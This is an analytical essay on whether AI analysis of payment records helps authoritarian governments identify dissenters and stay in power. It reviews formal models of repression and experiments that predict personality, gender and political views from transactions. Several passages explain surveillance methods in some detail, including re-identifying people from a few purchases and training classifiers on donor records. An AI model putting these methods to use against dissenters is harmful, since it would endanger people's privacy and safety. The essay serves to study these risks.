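# Could AI Analysis of Payment Data Make Authoritarian Rule More Durable?

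## What payment records show, who holds them, and what durable rule means

Financial surveillance means monitoring people's payments for signs of crime or disloyalty. Most countries built their systems to catch money launderers and people who finance terrorism. These systems rely largely on banks, which must identify their customers, record what they pay and to whom, and report suspicious payments. The same records can reveal political activity, such as a donation to a banned group or the purchase of a train ticket for the morning of a demonstration. Machine-learning programs can now sort millions of these records. The question is whether they help authoritarian governments find and punish their opponents, and whether those governments stay in power longer as a result.

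The V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg, rates how democratic countries are. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, with 74% of the world's people now living under autocratic rule, according to WEXFO (2026), a Norwegian free-expression forum. The share was 50% in 2005, according to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026).

### One payment, several copies

A payment record is the stored data on one payment, including at least the payer, the payee, the amount and the time. Many records also include the place, a short text the payer typed, and a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the merchant's type of business. A single record reveals little, but a year of them can reveal a lot about the payer. *Trump and the Future of Financial Surveillance* gives the example of its author, Kellerman, whose bank records would show regular rush-hour train trips to The Hague, and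 so probably a job there.

Cross-border payments carry more information. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, revised its rules in June 2025. Person-to-person transfers abroad above 1,000 dollars or euros will have to include standard details such as name, address and date of birth (FATF, 2025). The change takes effect by the end of 2030, and card purchases of goods and services are exempt from the full requirements. According to CGAP, a financial-inclusion group at the World Bank, the payment message includes the sender's address and the recipient's country and town, preferably in ISO 20022, a format that gives each item its own labelled field. The labels make analysis easier because a program doesn't have to guess which words are a street and which are a surname.

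When someone pays €40 by card in a bookshop, the terminal sends the card number, the amount, the time and the shop's identity to the shop's bank. That bank forwards these details to the card network, such as Visa, which forwards them to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks the balance and sends back an approval within a second or two. Over the next day or so, the network works out what the banks owe one another, and they settle the difference, often through accounts at the central bank.

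The organizations involved in a card payment each keep different records. When someone buys a book, the shop records the title but usually not the buyer's name. The card network records the card number and the shop, whichever bank issued the card. The customer's own bank can link the purchase to a name, an address, a salary and ten years of other purchases. The central bank receives a total for payments between banks, which doesn't identify the bookshop.

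A payment app changes who holds these records. Suppose the same customer uses an app to send a friend €20 and types "for the bus" in the note. If both keep money in the app, the transfer is only a change in the company's own ledger, which now holds both identities, the note and the time. The customer's bank has a record of the earlier top-up but not of the transfer to the friend. If the app draws on bank accounts instead, the instruction may go through a clearing house, which passes payment messages between banks and calculates what each owes. In that case, both banks and the clearing house have copies too. Many central banks handle only the final totals, but Brazil's runs the country's instant-payment system, Pix, and so processes individual transfers. In China, a clearing house under central bank supervision stands between the big apps and the banks.

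### How the state gets at the records

Few governments can see everyone's payments in one place. States rely on banks, as Kellerman explains. The law requires a bank to draw up a risk profile of each customer, monitor the account, and send the authorities a suspicious-transaction report where necessary. A standard trigger is structuring, when a customer splits a large sum into smaller ones to stay under a reporting threshold. Banks also consider details about the customer, such as country of origin, occupation and mentions in the news. A state agency called a financial intelligence unit collects the reports, compares them with other files and passes the promising ones to police or prosecutors. In the United States that agency is FinCEN, part of the Treasury.

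Authorities can broaden what counts as suspicious. In 2024 a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives alleged that, after the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, federal law enforcement had suggested that banks filter payments on Zelle, a bank-to-bank transfer service, for words like "MAGA" and "TRUMP". The committee also said that FinCEN had circulated material on using merchant category codes to look for extremists, with sporting-goods chains among the examples. Kellerman points out that the search terms also included "KAMALA", "PELOSI" and "SCHUMER", so the episode looks less partisan than the committee suggested, but hardly less intrusive. The suggested filter was a word search, which needed no machine learning.

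An investigator who already has a person's name can skip the reports and order the bank to hand over the account's history. Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023), in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, note that internet providers in every country must obey local laws that require them to hand over data, but that in most autocracies the legal process serves to keep the ruler in power and nobody can enforce a right to privacy. Banks are in no better position to refuse, because they need a licence from the same government.

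The state can also freeze an account, which stops the holder from using the money in it. Depending on the country, a court, a prosecutor, the police, a minister or the financial intelligence unit may order a freeze, and banks sometimes block a customer on their own judgement of the risk. A freeze requires only a name, and it quickly disrupts daily life because the holder may still receive wages but cannot pay rent from the account.

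### What a classifier does, in numbers

Machine learning is most useful when the state has no name or keyword to search for. A classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a person or account is to belong to a category, such as "fraudster" or "member of a banned movement". Its developers train it on labelled examples, which are past cases whose true category they know, adjusting the model until its scores separate the categories well. They then test it on cases they held back, choose a cut-off, and flag every account that scores above it.

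Suppose a city has a million account holders, 1,000 of whom belong to a banned movement. The base rate, or the share of account holders who belong to the movement, is 0.1%. Suppose also that the classifier flags 80% of members (its recall) and 1% of everyone else (its false-alarm rate).

| | Members | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
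| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged people who really are members, here 800 out of 10,790, or 7.4%. More than nine in ten of the people flagged are innocent, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one innocent person in a hundred. With recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b, precision equals rb / (rb + f(1 − b)). When b is tiny, the innocent people counted in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the members counted in the first. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 44% if recall stayed the same, but a stricter cut-off usually misses more members.

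Whether 7.4% is high enough depends on how the police use the list. It is far too low to justify arrests, but it is 74 times the rate they would get if they picked people to wiretap at random.

Getting labelled examples may be the harder problem. Banks learn about much of their fraud from victims' complaints, but secret donations to the opposition have no victim to report them. The state's labels therefore come largely from people it has already caught, and a classifier trained on them will be best at finding similar people.

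### What it means for a government to last

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's ruler, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. This ended his own rule, but his movement stayed in power. Two days later Delcy Rodríguez took the oath as president before a National Assembly in which 256 of 285 deputies were loyal to the movement (D'Avigneau 2026, *¿Indestructibles?*).

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime as the basic rules, formal or informal, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policies. The regime ends when those rules change. Regime durability is therefore how long a ruling group and its rules stay in place, and researchers usually measure it as the yearly chance of collapse. Geddes and colleagues counted 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, with a median life of 14 years. The yearly risk of collapse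 ranged from about 2% for monarchies to about 13% for military governments.

Estimates of how long authoritarian rule lasts depend on what is measured. Dictators last about half as long as regimes. An unbroken stretch of autocracy, which may contain several regimes, has a median length of 23 or 28 years, depending on whose definition of democracy marks its end. Even researchers who share a definition of a regime disagree about cases. Geddes and colleagues treat the Iranian monarchy from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, while Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, start a new one after the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and another after the coup of 1953. A statistical study of whether surveillance prolongs authoritarian rule therefore relies on the choices made in its dataset.

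Historically, the greatest threat to autocrats came from insiders. In the 1960s and 1970s, almost half of those who lost office were removed by a military coup. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, found that this share had dropped below 10% in the decade to 2012, while the share who left amid revolt had tripled since the end of the Cold War, from 4% to 12%. The two threats overlap, because protests tend to bring a ruler down when the elite has split and the security forces will not defend the regime. Some governments also fall to invasion or rebel victory.

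Elections matter mainly where a leader has not finished dismantling democracy. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Javier Corrales and Susan Stokes count 27 episodes of democratic erosion since 1999 and find that elections were the most common way for leaders to leave office, as with Viktor Orbán's defeat in Hungary in April 2026. Only two presidents, those of Nicaragua and Venezuela, established a consolidated authoritarian system.

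Authoritarian regimes usually survive the leader's death in office. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 cases of dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of them, the regime remained intact through the following year, according to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a news item on their study.

Payment analysis could plausibly help against some of these dangers but not others. It might show who pays for a protest movement's buses or an opposition party's posters. It might miss a coup, which takes a handful of officers and perhaps no payments. It would not help against old age or a foreign army.

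### The chain from payment record to longer rule

For AI analysis of payment data to make authoritarian rule more durable, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Companies or the state collect payment records, and the state can obtain them.
2. Analysis of the records finds dissenters.
3. The state punishes those people, for example with arrest or an account freeze.
4. Others take fright, or the movement fails to organise without its members and money.
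5. The government lasts longer than it otherwise would have.

The effect can fail at any step. A list of dissenters does little to keep a leader in power if officers will not act on it. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) found that long-serving autocrats who died in office had one factor in common, which was agreement within the elite about using repression. They also found that repression rose towards the end of long tenures, however the leader left. Because repression can rise before a leader's fall as well as prevent one, a simple correlation between repression and loss of power is hard to interpret.

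Surveillance may also frighten people less than rulers intend. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that public protest in China has kept rising under one of the world's most elaborate surveillance systems, though they allow that surveillance may be suppressing dissent that would otherwise have occurred. Protest over unpaid wages can persist for years without threatening the government's survival.

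No single kind of evidence covers all five steps. Experiments on transaction data test whether analysis can find people. Prosecutions and account freezes are evidence of punishment, and surveys provide evidence on whether it frightens others. Cross-country statistics measure regime survival but leave out most of the steps before it. Formal models show what should follow from each step if their assumptions hold. Research on privacy-preserving digital money concerns the collection of records, the only step that engineers can block.

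AI mainly helps to find dissenters, and even there the payment records may contribute more than the AI does. Carrozza and colleagues describe AI as one layer in a stack of control technologies that includes payment systems, and say that it adds speed, scale and the capacity to adapt. This contribution is hard to measure, as an experiment on ordinary crime illustrates. In *Project Hertha*, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, worked with the Bank of England on simulated data for 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. When banks could use AI analysis of the whole payment system, they found 12% more illicit accounts than they did without it, and 26% more when the criminals' behaviour had not been seen before.

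The gain came from both the model and the ability to see payments across all the banks, and the headline figures do not separate their effects. The same problem arises when a police force acquires a national payments database and a classifier in the same year. Crediting AI with an arrest requires knowing that a name search, a keyword filter or an informer would not have led to the same person.

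## What formal models predict when rulers can see more

Rulers who punish criticism hear less of it. In December 1989, Romania's communist leader, Nicolae Ceauşescu, addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He expected cheers, but the crowd jeered him. He and his wife were executed four days later.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) discusses a problem that the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. The more a ruler frightens people, the less they say, so a feared ruler knows little about the discontent that could end the regime. People profess support in public and keep their real opinions to themselves, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification.

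Surveillance might solve this problem by revealing what people will not say. Several political scientists have studied the consequences with formal models. The modeller specifies the players, their options and their goals, then calculates how they would act if each pursued their own interest.

### Guessing whether the cheering is sincere

Gehlbach and colleagues model Wintrobe's problem as a game between a ruler and an opposition, neither of whom knows whether the ruler is popular. Both see the same public signal, such as the mood at a rally. The signal is always favourable if the ruler is popular, but it is sometimes favourable for an unpopular ruler too, because people fake their support. They do so more often in a more repressive state.

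The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces. Mobilising guarantees survival but is costly, though less so in a repressive state that already employs the personnel. The opposition sees that decision and chooses whether to mount a challenge, which is also costly. The challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised. Holding power is worth 1 to either side.

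Suppose both sides initially put the chance that the ruler is popular at 40%, and that challenging reduces the opposition's payoff by 0.3. The opposition then challenges if it thinks the chance that the ruler is unpopular is above 30%. In a mild regime, where an unpopular ruler gets a favourable signal one time in five, such a signal raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 77%. That leaves a 23% chance that the ruler is unpopular, so the opposition does not challenge and the ruler does not need the security forces.

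In a harsher regime, an unpopular ruler might get a favourable signal half the time. That signal then implies only a 57% chance that the ruler is popular, and the opposition challenges. If mobilising would reduce the ruler's payoff by 0.6, to 0.4, gambling on the 57% chance is better. The ruler has a 43% chance of losing that gamble, as Ceauşescu did. In the harshest regimes, the ruler gives up little by mobilising and nobody trusts a favourable signal, so the ruler calls out the forces whether or not a threat exists.

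Gehlbach and colleagues leave surveillance out of their game, but a variation on the example illustrates its value. If the ruler alone could find out whether the cheering was sincere, the ruler could pay for mobilisation only when unpopular, raising the ruler's expected payoff from 0.57 to 0.74.

Secret files cannot persuade the opposition to stay at home, however, because it never sees them. Gehlbach and colleagues find that a semi-competitive election can, if the ruler rigs it enough to win often but not always. A win is convincing because the ruler could have lost. In the example, the best-designed election is worth 0.82 to the ruler, more than perfect secret knowledge. A ruler can lose such a vote, as Augusto Pinochet did in 1988, when he lost a referendum on extending his rule in Chile and had to step down.

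### Replacing benefits with arrests

Police care more about who the ruler's opponents are than about how popular the ruler is. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that digital surveillance mainly helps identify opponents, and that this information changes how the ruler treats everyone else.

Xu describes the theory in words rather than as a formal game. It has a ruler and two kinds of discontented citizen: a few radicals, who are more likely to organise a protest, and many moderates, who will join one. A protest that threatens the government needs both groups, so the ruler can prevent it by keeping either one away.

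Benefits for everyone, such as clinics, schools and pensions, keep moderates from protesting but do not win over radicals, who would demand too much. Arresting the radicals also works, provided the police can identify them. Xu rules out two other options as everyday policy. Repressing people indiscriminately provokes a backlash and can split the elite. Buying off radicals one by one is expensive and unreliable, because the ruler may stop paying once the danger has passed, and the radicals may take the money and protest anyway.

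The choice therefore depends on the chance of finding the radicals in time. Call that chance d. Let B be the cost of benefits for everyone, C the cost of targeted policing, and V the ruler's loss if a protest breaks out. If benefits always prevent a protest, and policing prevents it with probability d, the ruler prefers policing when

C + (1 − d)V < B.

With V at 100, B at 30 and C at 10, policing costs less than clinics once d exceeds 80%. A ruler who can find the radicals 70% of the time will pay for clinics, since policing would cost 40 on average. If surveillance raises d to 90%, policing costs 20 and the ruler saves 10 by switching from clinics.

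Citizens are worse off because the radicals go to prison and everyone else gets fewer benefits, including people who never meant to protest. Xu expects better-informed autocrats to repress more, whereas earlier writers had hoped they would make more concessions to public opinion. A comparison of Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems fits Xu's prediction.

This result holds only if the ruler pays for benefits mainly to prevent unrest. Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships that cannot buy support with oil money or similar revenue. But even in those dictatorships, rulers can threaten to withhold benefits. Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent (2022), in *Political Control*, review research on how rulers use welfare to coerce people as well as to win them over. A government that knows who its opponents are might therefore keep its pension system but stop paying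 those opponents.

Xu's example from Venezuela supports the same conclusion. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. It distributed them in a program called Maisanta to officials, who could identify these voters just by looking up a name. Afterwards the voters' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points.

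A more damaging objection is that fear also corrupts the data. Xu concedes that arrests may teach people to hide their views better, which would lower d again, but argues that rulers can limit the damage by keeping repression quiet and making an example of only a few people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), however, argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a model trained on a frightened population learns from evasive and censored signals, and that any cut-off for labelling people "risky" either flags innocent people or misses opponents. They think AI is far better at confirming a known suspect's identity than at finding an unknown one among millions.

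If they are right, a ruler who has already cut benefits could be in trouble, because the police would find fewer radicals just as moderates had more to complain about. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models the citizens' side, with each person weighing the wish to speak against the risk.

### When technology helps both sides

In Xu's model, the ruler gets better tools while the opposition's stay the same. But a phone that the police can track also lets its owner call people to a rally. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a game-theoretic model that includes both effects.

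In one model, a government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, meaning action against opponents before they can organise. At the same time, an opposition group chooses how much effort to put into organising. The government's effort determines the chance that it stifles the group early. If the government fails to do so, the group's effort determines the chance that the government falls. The government receives 1 if it survives and 0 if it falls, and the opposition receives the reverse. Each side's own effort reduces what it receives.

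In a simple version of Dragu and Lupu's model, the government stifles an opposition group with probability x, and a group that isn't stifled succeeds with probability y, so the government falls with probability (1 − x)y. The government's effort costs x²/2t and the opposition's costs y²/2t, where t is the level of technology. Doubling t therefore halves the cost of any given effort for both.

The government's best choice is x = ty, so it represses more when it expects more organising. The opposition's best choice is y = t(1 − x), so it organises less when it expects more repression. Solving the two equations gives x = t²/(1 + t²) and y = t/(1 + t²).

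| Technology (t) | Chance the state stifles the group | Chance an unstifled group succeeds | Chance the government falls | Chance it falls if technology helps only the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% | 44% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% | 11% |

As technology improves, the state stifles the group more often. The government's risk of falling rises until the level of technology, t, reaches about 0.58. It then declines because the growing risk of early arrest outweighs the greater ease of organising. When technology helps only the state, the government's risk of falling drops with every improvement.

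The one odd result in the table is that the government is safer at t = 2 when technology helps both sides than when it helps the state alone, because it represses a stronger opposition much harder. But its payoff is still lower than when technology helps only the state, once the effort of repression is subtracted.

Dragu and Lupu prove that, in every version of their game, better technology brings more preventive repression and a higher chance of stopping the opposition early. This holds even when technology helps only the organisers, because the government anticipates the extra organising and responds. The proof does not establish that the state gains on balance, though people sometimes read it that way, because whether the government becomes less likely to fall depends on the starting point. Since t has no unit, nobody can say whether Iran or Vietnam today is to the left or the right of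 the peak.

The state's advantage comes largely from the order of events. The group's effort counts only if the group escapes early repression, and nothing it does makes escape more likely. Dissidents in the game can choose how much to organise but cannot hide, whereas real opponents use encrypted messages and cash, and keep their circles small. If the opposition could put resources into secrecy, it would push x down, and the government's gain would depend on whether hiding took fewer resources than looking.

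Dragu and Lupu also assume that arrests never anger new people into protesting, although Xu gives backlash as a reason rulers avoid indiscriminate repression. That assumption would fit a tool better if it mostly caught actual opponents.

### Fewer policemen to trust

Rulers have traditionally relied on large numbers of people to watch the population, and those people can turn on them. An informer may invent reports, and a secret policeman may take bribes or warn a relative. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person depends on another's work and cannot easily check it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, Feldstein argues that AI helps autocrats with this problem. A program that scans records has no personal loyalties or interests, and it needs few operators. Feldstein adds that it costs much less than traditional surveillance.

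Xu also argues that in-person surveillance on the scale of the Stasi's, East Germany's secret police, requires a big organisation whose members may themselves threaten the dictator. If digital surveillance lets a ruler stop protests early, the ruler relies less on soldiers to put them down and has less reason to fear a military takeover. Xu offers this as an idea for future research and does not test it.

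Evidence from China suggests that the technology has disciplined staff more than it has replaced them. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, studied the "grid workers" who patrol neighbourhoods, monitor households and mediate disputes. They must carry smartphones that track their movements, and upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Zhang's team analysed 51,611 government procurement contracts and found a statistically significant fall in protests in cities that monitored their grid workers this way, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). This supports Feldstein on loyalty, and suggests that preventing protests still requires people to visit households in person.

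Officials can also mislead the ruler through the system itself. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Chinese officials have an incentive to hide unrest when Beijing demands stability and to exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell the software have reasons to overstate its accuracy. Local officials may also use a central system for their own ends. During a 2022 banking scandal in Henan province, they reportedly used the health-code system, which was meant to control Covid, against depositors, turning their codes red to stop them travelling to protest.

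None of these games includes a rival inside the regime, although coups were once the most common way for dictators to lose office. Automation may even make coups easier. If a handful of people can run the surveillance system, whoever controls them holds a large share of the state's power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an extreme case in which one official or company head has exclusive access to superintelligent AI and uses it to seize power. Controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

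A classifier for bank transfers is a much weaker weapon, but a ruler could still use it on the accounts of ministers and generals to spot an unexplained fortune or payments between two commanders. A security chief with the same access could use the records for blackmail. Whether payment analysis protects the ruler from the elite therefore depends on who can run the searches, a factor the models leave out.

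### From opinions to payments

Payment records differ from the signals in these models because they show what people did. Anyone can cheer without meaning it, so a rally is poor evidence of support. A donation to a banned group costs money and is much harder to explain away.

People can easily avoid leaving a payment record, though. A frightened opposition supporter can give cash or give nothing, so fear removes information from payment data, even as it leads people to fake support for the ruler in public. If donations to an opposition group halve after a round of arrests, the police cannot tell whether its support has collapsed or its donors have switched to cash. This is a form of the dictator's dilemma, and a better classifier cannot solve it because it cannot analyze payments that nobody recorded.

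Payment data are also a weak guide to whether the ruler is popular, which is the question in Gehlbach and colleagues' game. Most spending goes on things like food and rent, which have little to do with politics. A rush to withdraw savings might mean that people distrust the government, or only that they have heard a rumour about a bank.

Xu's argument applies better to payment data, because it depends on identifying individuals, and bank records are tied to names. Organisers also often pay for things like buses and leaflets before a protest, when preventive repression is still possible. Payment data helps rulers less against people who organise without spending money, and some payments are ambiguous. For example, a transfer to a lawyer may be for a dissident's defence or for a divorce.

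Payment apps and the analysis of their records fit different games in Dragu and Lupu's work. An app helps both sides, since a movement can use it to collect small sums from thousands of supporters overnight. A classifier that searches the app's records helps only the state, and in that game the government's risk of falling always declines. Dragu and Lupu expect governments to block technologies that help only organisers and to welcome those that help only with control. A government that licenses payment companies can do this by approving traceable apps and banning anonymous ones.

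Digital payments also ease a second dilemma that Dragu and Lupu discuss. Economic growth requires new technology, but that technology may help the opposition. They suggest that a ruler can escape this dilemma if the technology gathers information in a centralised, searchable form, unlike landline telephones, where somebody had to listen to every call. Digital payments produce such records and make trade easier, so a government can promote them for purely economic reasons and still gain the means of surveillance.

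The models are least useful for isolating what AI itself contributes. Dragu and Lupu represent all technology with a single number, t, and Xu's probability of finding radicals covers everything from cameras to databases. A law forcing banks to share their records would raise both quantities, and so would a classifier that searched those records better.

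## What experiments show a person's payments reveal

Unlike the formal models, experiments on real card and bank data partly separate what the records reveal from what the analysis adds. Most were designed to study privacy, marketing or fraud, and only a few to predict people's politics.

### Payments that need no interpretation

Suppose a government bans a charity and then asks a bank who donated. The bank searches for the charity's account number and gets a list of donors, with dates and amounts. Nobody has to infer the donors' opinions, and the bank could have run the same search decades ago.

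Newer software helps when the evidence is in the note the payer typed. Venmo, an American app for paying friends, makes these notes public unless the user changes a setting. In *I know what you did on Venmo*, Tandon, Charnsethikul and colleagues (2022) used fixed word patterns and a language model called BERT to find sensitive notes in 389 million public payments made over eight years. About 41 million notes (10.5%) revealed something like an illness, drug use or a political leaning. They involved 8.5 million people, or 38% of the users in the data, though only some of the notes were political.

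A language model may recognise a slang name for a banned movement that is missing from a keyword list, but only if someone has written the name in a payment note. Tandon and colleagues found that people who wanted privacy made their notes private or cryptic, and software can infer very little from a note that reads "lunch".

### Finding one person among a million

Companies that share payment data usually remove the names first. *Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015) tested how well this protects people, using three months of credit-card records for 1.1 million people. Knowing the place and time of four of a person's purchases was enough to pick out that person's records in 90% of cases. Knowing the price as well raised the risk of re-identification by 22% on average. Coarser data still offered little anonymity, and women were easier to re-identify than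 men.

Four purchases are enough to single someone out because people's routines overlap so little. Thousands of people may shop at the same supermarket on a Monday evening, but few of them also visit the same pharmacy on Tuesday and the same café on Thursday. Location data show the same pattern. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) tested the movement records of 100,000 people in Japan and found that knowing one place and time singled out about 13% of them, and knowing two singled out about 97%.

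The 90% figure applies to a database of 1.1 million people. In a database covering a whole country, more people would share any four purchases, so an investigator might need to know five or six. Singling out a record also doesn't name the person, because somebody must still link the record to an identity. For this reason, *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), which examines search-engine data, treats uniqueness as only an indicator of risk.

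That last step is easy for police who can order a bank to name the cardholder, so they could identify a stranger. If officers know roughly when a masked protester bought water at one kiosk and a ticket at one station, they can ask which cards were used in both places at those times. A few such sightings would usually leave one card. The search needs no machine learning because it only compares lists, but it works only on somebody the police have already noticed.

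### Guessing what people are like

Investigators need machine learning more when the records don't directly state what they want to know. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019) combined two million spending records with survey answers from the 2,193 account holders. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each person's scores on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

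The correlation between the predicted and measured scores was only .15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the scores follow a bell curve, the model would put about 55 people in 100 in the correct half of the population for a trait such as extraversion, compared with 50 for a coin toss. The model did better on some narrower traits, such as materialism, where the correlation was .33 and it would put about 61 people in 100 in the correct half.

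Basic facts about a person are much easier to predict. *LATTE* (2025), a neural network for bank clients' transactions, predicted gender with an AUC of 0.900. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing would give 0.5. It also put 66.5% of clients in the correct one of four age groups. The four groups are equal in size in the standard public dataset for this test, from the Russian bank Sber (*Uniting contrastive and generative learning for event sequences models*, 2024), so guessing would give 25%. Simple summary statistics of the clients' payments did nearly as well, with 0.877 for gender and 62.9% for age, so most of the predictive power came from the data rather than the neural network.

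Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and AI for the Disadvantaged*, predicted legally protected characteristics, such as gender and disability, with very high accuracy from 180 million bank transactions. The transactions came from about 100,000 people who had applied to a British lender. The researchers had identified who was disabled from a few entries in the same transactions, so for disability they were testing whether the rest of a person's spending also reveals it. They also found that grouping customers, as marketers do, could separate them by sensitive traits even when the data did not include those traits.

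### Predicting political views

Political opinions probably affect fewer purchases than gender and age, which influence what nearly everyone buys. In *Purchase patterns, socioeconomic status, and political inclination*, Dong, Jahani and colleagues (2020) analysed millions of credit-card transactions by tens of thousands of people in two countries over several months. They found strong correlations between purchase patterns and both socioeconomic status and political inclination. They describe these as "societal indices" that purchase data might track across time and place, which is a claim more about populations than individuals. Even in a district that a party wins easily, a third of residents may vote against it, and those residents may shop much like their neighbours.

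Stobaugh and Murthy (2023), in *Predicting Gender and Political Affiliation Using Mobile Payment Data*, tried to predict people's politics from the notes on their Venmo payments. They hoped to survey 2,500 Republicans and 2,500 Democrats through Prolific, a service that recruits research participants. After a week they had 1,221 Republicans, of whom only 218 had enough public payments. To distinguish these from 218 Democrats, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary best separating two groups.

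The method identified the party correctly 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With 436 people, sampling error alone could move that figure by four or five points in either direction. The same method predicted gender with 91% accuracy. Notes reveal little about politics because many are very short. The most common length was a single character, and one emoji, such as a pizza, is poor evidence of how somebody votes.

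A much larger experiment did far better. *Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2026) used records from a payment card company that cover about 20% of all US consumption. Conway and Boxell were studying how customers react when a company takes a side on an issue such as gun control or gay rights, so they needed to know which side each customer was on.

The researchers began with more than 30 million cards whose holders had donated to political committees, charities and other non-profits with a clear position. They sorted these donors into two camps, placing donors to gay-rights groups, for example, with donors to groups that support stricter gun control. They then left out the donations and trained a classifier to predict each donor's camp, using whether the cardholder had ever bought anything at each of 1,000 merchants, facts about the cardholder's home county and, for a minority of cards,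 details from credit reports. They tested it on the 30% of donors they had held back.

| Information given to the classifier | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases only | 0.817 | 0.904 |
| Home county only | 0.660 | 0.722 |
| Credit-report details only | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| All three | 0.824 | 0.910 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of each camp that the classifier labels correctly, so guessing scores about 0.5. Purchases contributed far more to the predictions than home county did, so the classifier was not relying only on which donors lived in conservative places. The most useful predictors included media subscriptions and gifts to other non-profits, which are close to political statements.

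These results come from donors, who probably have stronger views than most people. Conway and Boxell assume that the same patterns hold for everyone else, and they trust the ranking of non-donors more than the exact probabilities. Their own results give some support for the ranking. When a company took a well-publicised stance, the non-donors whom the classifier rated as most sympathetic spent about 9% more there in the following month, and those it rated as most hostile spent about 6% less. (Both figures assume that a quarter of consumers had heard of the stance.)

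The method might work less well in an authoritarian country. Shops in the United States are unusually closely linked to politics. Stobaugh and Murthy note that in 2012 Barack Obama won 77% of the counties with a Whole Foods, an upmarket grocer, but only 29% of those with a Cracker Barrel, a chain of country-style restaurants. The classifier also had to separate two large groups, which is easier than finding a few thousand activists in a population of millions.

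Labelled examples would also be harder to get. Thirty million Americans supplied them by donating openly, which frightened opposition supporters avoid. But if a government bans opposition groups after years of tolerating them, the banks will still have records of who donated when it was legal. The government could train a classifier on those records, though the police might simply start with the people named in them.

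### How a transaction foundation model works

Conway and Boxell built a classifier for one question. Banks have traditionally built a separate model for each question they want to answer, such as who will repay a loan or which payment is fraudulent, with analysts choosing the inputs by hand. A transaction foundation model is a large neural network that a company trains once on many customers' payment histories and then adapts to different prediction tasks.

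*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model made by Revolut, a British financial technology company. Revolut trained it on 26 million user records from 111 countries, containing 24 billion events between 2023 and 2025. The events include payments, but also trades, messages from the company and movements within the app.

The software first converts each event, such as a card payment, into tokens, the small units that the network processes. Each field has a key, such as "amount" or "merchant category", and a value. For a €40 payment in a bookshop, the software puts the amount in a bucket with payments of a similar size, so the network may be unable to distinguish €40 from €41. The code for bookshops becomes one token. Text is split into fragments, so "metal plan" becomes "met", "al" and "plan". There are about 60 keys and 28,000 possible value tokens.

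The software also records the time between the payment and the customer's latest event. If that gap is t seconds, the network receives 8 × ln(1 + t/8), so an hour becomes 49, a day 74 and a year about 121. This formula preserves differences of minutes between recent events while keeping the numbers for old ones from becoming huge. The network also receives the hour, the day of the week and the day of the month.

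During training, the software hides parts of the payment history and the network has to fill them in. It hides individual tokens with 15% probability, whole events with 10%, and all the values of a particular field with 10%. To predict the hidden merchant category of a €3 payment at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday, the network has to learn something about commuting and coffee, and about this customer's habits. Training needs no labelled examples, because the hidden tokens are the correct answers.

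After training, the network can turn any customer's history into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. In the largest version, each summary is 1,024 numbers long. An analyst with a new question then leaves the network alone and fits a small linear model on top. For a yes-or-no question, this model computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ)),

where p is the estimated probability that the answer is yes, the z's are the numbers in the customer's embedding, and the analyst's labelled examples determine the weights w and the constant b. Fitting it typically takes a couple of minutes, according to Ostroukhov and colleagues.

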